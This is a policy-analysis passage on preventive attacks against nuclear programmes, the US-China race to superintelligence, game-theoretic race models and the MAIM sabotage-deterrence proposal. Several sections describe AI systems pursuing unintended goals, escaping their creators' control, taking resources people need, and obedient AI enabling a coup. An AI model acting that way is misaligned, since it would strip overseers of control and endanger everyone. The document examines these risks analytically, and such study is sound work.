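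Iran retaliated against targets in the Gulf states and elsewhere. The attempt to stop Iran's nuclear programme was far bloodier than the strike on Osirak. Estimates of deaths in Iran range from 3,375, by the UN's humanitarian office, to 7,650, by the human rights group Hengaw. Pakistan helped to arrange a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June. In the memorandum, Iran pledged not to build nuclear weapons, and Iran and the United States declared an end to military operations. About two weeks later the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

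By early December the talks had stalled. The two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In November Trump had called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in negotiations (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). On 1 December he said that the United States no longer needed an agreement. Iranian officials answered that they had plans to break the blockade and that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

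### What the bombing left behind

The second campaign damaged a plant at Khondab that made heavy water, which some reactors use, and the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz. It also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor at Bushehr. Yet in June 2026, after three months of war, the IAEA's assessment of the programme had barely changed. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped.

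Little had changed by November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The agency still did not know exactly where the newly declared plant at Isfahan was, or whether it held any uranium. Its head, Rafael Grossi, had said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels.

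The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring confused the victim with the aggressor. Iranian state media reported that Iran rejects unlimited inspections amid continued military threats (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The refusal may be meant to hide a weapons programme. It would also make sense for a government without one that feared inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets.

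The strikes set back Iran's ability to produce more enriched uranium, but they also ended most of the inspections that could have shown what Iran was doing with its existing stock. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief on earlier cases, warns that such attacks can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iran has not been shown to be following Iraq's path, but it has greater resources than Iraq had in 1981, including years of experience with centrifuges.

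A settlement would have to solve two commitment problems. Iran would have to show that it had given up the uranium and was not secretly enriching more. The United States and Israel would have to convince Iran that they would not attack once it had done so, which is difficult after a war that began two days after a round of talks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in April the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened "something like" the strikes of June 2025 if Iran did not surrender the uranium. Such a threat makes refusal more dangerous for Iran without making a promise of safety afterwards more credible.

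### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

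Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a history of violent conflict between the two states was an important predictor, with an estimated effect of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In 2020, other researchers obtained the same figure from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether the result would hold under different assumptions.

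Attacks are rare, so a few countries strongly influence any such pattern. Fuhrmann's survey lists more than a dozen since 1941, many of them during wars already under way, and Iraq was the target in at least five separate episodes between 1980 and 1998. All the attacks on states without nuclear weapons were against non-democracies. The attacker also benefits if the target depends on one vital facility, as Iraq did in 1981 and Syria did in 2007, when Israel bombed its unfinished reactor. Iran had several vital facilities.

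Governments have also considered many attacks that they did not carry out. Fuhrmann describes these cases, among others:

| Possible attacker | Target | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Officials judged the military costs too high |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Egypt had plans to destroy the Dimona nuclear site |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Soviet leaders considered strikes during a border crisis |
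| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–1987 | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off at the last minute |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | The two governments reached a temporary diplomatic bargain |

Several of these cases seem to contradict the finding that the expected consequences of an attack do not deter governments from launching one. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and American officials feared a major war in Korea. The most likely explanation is that governments consider an attack only when a rival frightens them, but the expected consequences can still stop them at the last stage. A statistical model that estimates average effects across many pairs of countries may not capture that final decision.

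### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China

The United States had a strong motive for preventive war after 1945. It was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes in the 1950s. NSC-68, the government's strategy review of April 1950, rejected the idea. It argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet forces could still have overrun most of Europe and Asia. In terms of the model, the war would have brought heavy losses without settling the stakes for good.

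China was a much weaker opponent, and President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His administration discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy nuclear plants and even attacking them with tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and designed for battlefield use. But American officials feared an attack could lead to a large war. An April 1964 State Department study also concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great risks, and that an attack would at best delay the bomb by a few years. China tested its first bomb that October.

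## The United States, China and the race to superintelligence

Many people who write about superintelligence expect it to change the balance of power, perhaps permanently, and far more than China's first atomic bomb did. Some want the United States to build it before China can. Others think trying to win such a race is one of the most likely ways for both countries to lose everything.

### The case for racing

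Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a long June 2024 essay. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do any job that people can do remotely, by about 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a condensed version by another writer, AGI would speed up AI research, leading to vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Those systems would then speed up every field of science and technology, with decisive military results.

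A country a few months behind might then never catch up. In the essay's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would provide "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that, without better security, American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He thought a treaty would be unstable because each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety.

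In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reports that commissioner Michael Kuiken said the United States had to be the first mover and that the government could proceed through contracts with AI companies.

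These arguments imply that a country should hold back only if it is nearly certain that its rival is holding back too, because a country that holds back alone may lose its independence for good. Advocates of racing doubt that any treaty could provide that certainty.

### Chips, minerals and talks

The United States has tried to slow China's AI development as well as stay ahead of it. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A year later it tightened the rules to cover slightly weaker chips that the American company Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. It has since loosened the rules several times, and now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts, lists this loosening as one way governments have not behaved as he expected.

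China responded by building up its own chip industry. In 2024 it set up a state investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for chipmaking, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips. It also used its dominance in refining minerals by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, from 2023 and for several rare earths from 2025. In October 2025 it announced much wider mineral controls but suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce.

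Export controls, like preventive attacks, aim to slow a rival's rise, but they carry much less risk of war. They may also have the same drawback as the raid on Osirak, since they give the target a reason to develop a supply that outsiders cannot cut off.

The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese government said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

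### Is China racing?

Competition over chips does not show that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the Commission's evidence "threadbare" in the Obsolete Newsletter. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, found that as of early 2025 the Chinese leadership had stated no clear view on pursuing superintelligence. AI was one of its many priorities, and the leadership seemed mostly interested in particular applications.

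Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reached a similar judgement in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They write that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and could profit from policies that favour competition.

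Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop it with more than $53 billion in investment. The plan is not the government's, but American companies were also ahead of their government in pursuing superintelligence. A secret state project would leave little trace in officials' speeches, although its data centres would be hard to hide.

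China is competing hard in AI, but on balance the public evidence does not show a national drive to win a race to superintelligence. American policy could still provoke such a drive. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese planner who believed him would have good reason to start racing.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The case for racing depends on what the winner would gain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Such an advantage requires much more than being the strongest country. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. On North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, a small group of people with Stone Age technology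 has repeatedly driven off outsiders.

The island is a weak example, since outsiders have little to gain there and have mostly left its people alone. In all these cases, the stronger side also cared about the harm to people that winning would cause, and a side without such scruples might need less of an advantage to win.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticises the case for racing on its own terms. It argues that, for that case to hold, the gain in military power would have to come very suddenly. If it came gradually, rivals could keep up by running their own projects or interfere before it was complete. The gain would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

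James Fearon, whose account of why bargaining fails before wars appeared in the previous section, doubts that AI could do this. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea is poor and has a small fraction of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even enormous economic growth from AI would therefore not enable one nuclear power to conquer another.

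To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would require thousands of steps to work together in an operation that nobody could realistically test. The defender could add decoys, choose its moves at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or put missile submarines in large lakes. A country facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle bombs into its rival's territory or release underwater drones near its rival's ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

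Aschenbrenner and others expect AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to make missile defences that can stop every missile. Fearon concedes that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of leaders and officers, but he considers this fanciful. He also doubts the value of reasoning about a superintelligence that, by definition, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

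Fearon's argument is persuasive as long as nuclear powers have time to adapt, but a sudden jump in capability could come too fast for that. Countries without nuclear weapons would not have the same protection. His argument concerns what AI could do for a government that controls it, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own.

Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a false belief in a decisive advantage could also be dangerous. The Soviet Union's mistaken belief about the range of the Pershing II missile is an example.

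### Three routes to existential catastrophe

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. They conclude that a race would then be extremely dangerous, because the same premises make war more likely and loss of control more damaging. Even a successful project could give too much power to the few people who ran it.

If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have a strong motive to stop that project by force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this. First, China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have little need to race. Second, the project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the data centres, energy and staff it would need. Third, China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the United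 States would not have the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety. If China kept up by stealing American research, it would have less reason to attack, but the United States would lose its lead.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a war between nuclear powers over "ostensibly harmless activity" is hard to imagine. But a race could lead to war in other ways. Governments might let AI make nuclear launch decisions to save time. They cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also become more dangerous.

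Most wars, perhaps even most nuclear wars, would leave enough survivors to rebuild. A war would be an existential catastrophe if it killed nearly everyone or destroyed any prospect of recovery. New biological weapons, which AI may make easier to develop, would increase that danger.

The second route is loss of control. Developers do not know how to make sure an AI system pursues the goals they intend, and almost any unintended goal would be easier to achieve with more power and without human interference. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its creators if it escaped their control. The rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would also leave little time to develop new safeguards, and racing would tempt governments to move resources from safety to capability.

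Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. Even without war or malice, humanity could then die out because an AI system took resources that people need to survive, or people could live on but never regain control of their future.

In the third route, one side builds superintelligence, keeps control of it and faces no one able to resist. Aschenbrenner feared that a hostile power could use it to make totalitarian rule permanent. Katzke and Futerman answer that a victory for the United States could also destroy American democracy. The company, project leaders or officials who controlled the system would gain as decisive an advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race would increase the danger because the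 work would be fast and secret, with little public oversight.

Past tyrannies ended when foreign armies defeated them, rulers died without strong successors, or soldiers refused to fire on crowds. If the winner of the race had obedient AI systems, it could rule without human soldiers and would have no foreign army to fear. Such a regime could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, if it permanently prevented people from choosing a better future.

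Proliferation could also make a disaster more likely. Fearon worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups to make biological weapons than about one country conquering another. Rival projects that cut corners on security would make it easier for such groups to steal the most capable systems.

### When racing stops paying

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could knowingly accept such risks. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will build. But if it were confident that China would hold back, it would prefer to hold back too, which makes this a trust dilemma.

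*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, presents a simple model that separates the two games. W is the value of winning and keeping control, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth −W. D is the size of the loss from catastrophe, and q is the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. In the notation of the report's first section, the payoffs are:

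R (both hold back) = 0

T (race alone) = (1 − q)W − qD

P (both race) = −qD

S (hold back alone) = −(1 − q)W − qD

Racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means

q < W / (W + D).

If D is nine times W, the limit is 1/10, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control is below 10 per cent and a stag hunt when it is above. With these payoffs, the trust formula gives the confidence that each side needs in the other's restraint as (1 − q)W / (qD). The table uses W = 1 and D = 9.

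| Chance that the winner loses control | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | No confidence is enough |
| 11% | −0.10 | −0.99 | −1.88 | 90% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% |
| 30% | −2.00 | −2.70 | −3.40 | 26% |

When the risk is just above the 10 per cent limit, restraint is possible but fragile, because even a little doubt about the rival is enough to restart the race. A worse outcome from losing to a rival would leave this limit unchanged but raise the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back. If losing were worth −4 instead of −1, the required confidence at a 20 per cent risk would rise from 44 to 67 per cent. Advocates of racing are therefore right that fear of Chinese dominance makes restraint harder, but in this model that fear cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's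 dilemma.

The result depends heavily on W. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, winning is worth less. Halving W would lower the limit from 10 to about 5 per cent. On the other hand, one commenter on the essay argued that a leader might accept a large risk to the world in the hope that superintelligence would cure ageing and let them live almost forever.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that AGI is certain to arrive and examine only whether countries should hurry. In their model, the country that gets there first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A careful country competing with a hasty one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both payoffs fall by c because the risk of disaster is greater.

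Hurrying alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 1/2 to 1 − x, which is worth (1/2 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is smaller, they can both settle on being careful. For example, if coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and x is 0.3, the gain is 2. If x is 0.45, the gain falls to 0.5. Sharing the benefits of AGI would also reduce the gain, by bringing B closer to A.

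### Leaders and followers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Teams could skimp on safety to move faster, and both competitive pressure and knowledge of rivals' progress made disaster more likely. The model assumed that a catastrophe would be no worse for a team than losing the race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit and let one country start ahead. Each country either races or pauses to take full precautions. A racing country is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. They based this figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. Four situations can result:

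- In Safe Harmony, both countries pause.
- In Trust, the two are in a stag hunt, so they may both pause or both race.
- In Preemption, both race. The name refers to fear of being overtaken rather than to a military strike.
- In Subversion, the country that is ahead pauses, but the one behind races to overtake it.

The formulas show how bad a catastrophe has to be for each situation to arise. The costs in the table are multiples of the value of a safe win. The calculation assumes that the winner takes everything and that a country's lead is a fairly reliable guide to who will win.

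| Situation | Neither country ahead | One country well ahead (88% likely to win if both make the same choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The second column partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a comfortable lead. A country that is well ahead can pause at a much lower cost of catastrophe. But if the cost is only moderate, the country behind uses the pause to try to win, and the risk of catastrophe remains. Pausing also becomes more attractive when it is less certain that anyone can build superintelligence. Doubling the model's measure of this uncertainty lowers the threshold for Safe Harmony in an even race from 8.9 to 2.2.

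The model's assumptions favor pausing, because even when both countries pause, one of them still wins without any risk. A pause here means careful development instead of a permanent ban, and it would be worth much less if nobody could make superintelligence safe.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger of losing control. They cite the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks, and the network of AI safety institutes that followed. These examples are weak evidence about current American policy, since Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended.

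### Beliefs, prizes and players

All these models depend on what leaders believe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Xi has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though it is hard to know how much that affects Chinese policy. Suppose D is nine times W, and one government puts the risk at 20 per cent while the other puts it at 2 per cent. The less worried government would prefer to race whatever its rival did, so the more worried one could not rely on restraint.

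The models also differ on whether the prize can be shared. The losing side could also benefit from new medicines and cheaper goods, and both sides could agree in advance on how to divide much of the wealth. Military dominance is much harder to divide, and the commitment problem would make a promise to share it hard to believe. Rivals therefore have more room to bargain if superintelligence mainly brings wealth and spreads gradually than if it brings sudden military power.

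Companies are doing most of the work in this race, so it is not only a contest between two governments. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be reckless. If each of ten developers independently had a 5 per cent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 per cent. Few of those projects could afford to build a leading system today, but an agreement between the United States and China would still have to bind the companies that can.

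*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models two governments but lets them interfere with each other. In the simplest version, each sabotages the other's programme, although both would gain more from cooperating. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. The two may have reason to cooperate only when the risks of misuse and loss of control build up over time.

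### Would faster progress be safer?

In her chapter of a joint work with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI may be more dangerous than its arrival. Governments are most likely to miscalculate, she writes, when they cannot tell what their rivals have built or intend to do with it. Faster progress would shorten this period if others could see it through published test results and signs such as computing power and energy use. Advanced AI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

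Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but many experts now expect it within a decade. If they are right, the uncertain period will be short even without deliberate acceleration. Kreps also admits openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may give an advantage to one that does not.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, replies in the same collection that speed makes companies careless. By 2025, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to examine a model, whereas two years earlier developers had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

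The earlier finding by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman raises another difficulty for Kreps, because governments that learn exactly how close a rival is may cut more corners to stay ahead. Information about a rival's safety precautions is less likely to have this effect, because a country that sees its rival testing carefully has less to lose by doing the same. But Kreps expects governments to watch test scores and energy use, which mostly show how capable a rival's systems are.

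## Two proposals for the leading AI powers: threatened sabotage and credible restraint

If the United States and China cannot trust each other to hold back, each needs another way to protect itself against a rival's superintelligence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Under an alternative proposal, the leading country would show that it will not use superintelligence to threaten other countries' survival. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, propose combining restraint with better protection against attack.

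### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI. They argue that a state has reason to stop a rival that is racing towards superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, or keep control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the state may not survive either outcome.

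They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow into an enormous gap. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even a country's allies would be alarmed, because they would also suffer if it lost control of its AI.

They argue that sabotage is feasible because advanced AI has a few weak points. Developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

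A state would begin by spying on its rival's project. If what it found alarmed it, it could covertly disrupt the training of the rival's AI systems, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally strike them physically. Each step would signal growing alarm and leave the rival time to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose measures to keep this process under control. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They would build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They would learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services, at first by spying and later through agreed inspections. They would avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope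 this would hold for some years, until states could verify a more stable arrangement.

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. But under MAIM, a state attacks first, to stop a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most attacks under MAIM would instead be preventive, since the attacker would be acting on what its rival might be able to do later.

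### What rivals could see

MAIM depends on states knowing roughly how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a state could miss a breakthrough and respond too late, or mistake ordinary work for a threat. For example, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

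Intelligence agencies can monitor chips and data centres fairly easily, but not improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Agencies would also have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival may treat monitoring as an attempt to overtake it. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced.

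AI Frontiers also describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack if it thinks a breakthrough is near, and so considers attacking first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, applied to attacks on data centres instead of airfields.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would suffer from poor visibility. They think MAIM would help, because states rarely accept inspections without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage would provide one. The first point is correct, but MAIM also makes mistakes more dangerous. A false alarm that might otherwise lead a government to spend more on its own AI could lead to an attack under MAIM. The Soviet watch for a nuclear strike did limited harm largely because Soviet leaders did not act on its alarms.

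### Where the threshold would be

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear line that a rival must not cross, and that the other three are doubtful. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

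Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a threshold. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier threshold if necessary. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds, since laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and people still obey them. If all other communication failed, a first limited attack would show the rival that it had gone too far.

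A recursion is a better threshold than "AGI", but it would be hard to recognise from outside, because companies can hand research over to AI gradually and satellites cannot show how many of a laboratory's decisions people still make. A vague threshold may encourage a cautious government to stay well back, but a bolder one may cross it without knowing. The crisis would then start with the attack meant to clarify the threshold.

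Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because sabotage makes a project less worthwhile whoever is responsible. That may be true when deterrence works by making projects fail repeatedly. But the escalation ladder works as a form of communication only if the victim can identify the attacker. After an anonymous attack, the victim cannot tell whose threshold it crossed or how to prevent the next attack.

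### Whether sabotage could succeed without a war

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such defences would take time and money and make the AI project less competitive.

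This disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A cyberattack that delays a project by three months may be enough for an attacker that is four months behind, but useless to one that is two years behind. Sabotage therefore favours close followers, even though they need it less.

The danger of escalation is harder to answer. In 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think this could deter China from sabotaging American AI projects, since Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American threats as proof that vague thresholds work, because no rival has taken down the US power grid. But if those threats protect the grid, they may protect data centres too, which would make China's threat of sabotage much weaker.

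Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that the race itself creates the danger of war. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost all hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems. Cheaper, less violent options could prevent such a war. This is their best argument for the lower steps of the escalation ladder. It is a weaker argument for strikes on data centres, which could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

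### Whether the threat would deter or drive work into hiding

Rehman and his colleagues also doubted that the threat would stop a determined state. Such a state would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or continued and suffered sabotage, so it might as well continue.

A simple calculation shows when they are right. Let stopping be worth 0 and winning the race be worth 10, and let s be the chance that the project escapes sabotage. If sabotage destroys only the project, racing is worth 10s, which is better than stopping for any s above 0. If sabotage also does other damage worth 2, racing is better only when

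10s > 2(1 − s), or s > 1/6.

If the other damage is worth 10, the threshold rises to 1/2. Sabotage therefore deters best when it is nearly certain to work or does a lot of other damage, but that damage also makes retaliation more likely. The calculation leaves out the cost of the project and the risk of losing control of it, both of which would make stopping more attractive.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop the race. A state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow its progress. Rivals could also tie their threats to the riskiest methods, which would give the state a reason to choose safer ones.

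The threat of sabotage might also push AI research into secret, heavily protected sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if a state protected its project and refused inspections despite repeated warnings, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a state acting only out of fear would also want to protect a project that others had threatened to destroy. Dean Acheson made the same mistake when he took Soviet objections to NATO as evidence of hostile intentions.

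Their comparison with Iran has also become less encouraging since they wrote. The bombing ended most inspections there. Sabotage under MAIM could likewise destroy the visibility that MAIM depends on, because a country that had just lost a data centre would be unlikely to let the attacker's inspectors into the next one.

### How likely are attacks on AI projects?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined when states might use force over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, lists the four variables in their framework:

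- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well different kinds of preventive attack would work
- how much those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If countries adopt AI more slowly, those behind have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

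They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one, possibly because a country with AGI could use it to make an attack cheaper and more effective. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, so the motive alone is not enough to cause an attack.

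Some Americans now want their government to prepare to carry out such attacks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the US government to study whether strikes on Chinese data centres could stop China from reaching AGI first. Chinese planners who read the report would have more reason to protect their data centres.

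Delaney, in contrast, puts numbers on a possible Chinese attempt to stop the United States. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, divides the prediction into three steps:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
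| If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

Delaney's result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates behind it. Raising each estimate by 10 points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by the same amount gives 15 per cent. The result is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely, because Delaney includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage that might never lead to war. All these figures are informed guesses, because there is no record of earlier races to superintelligence.

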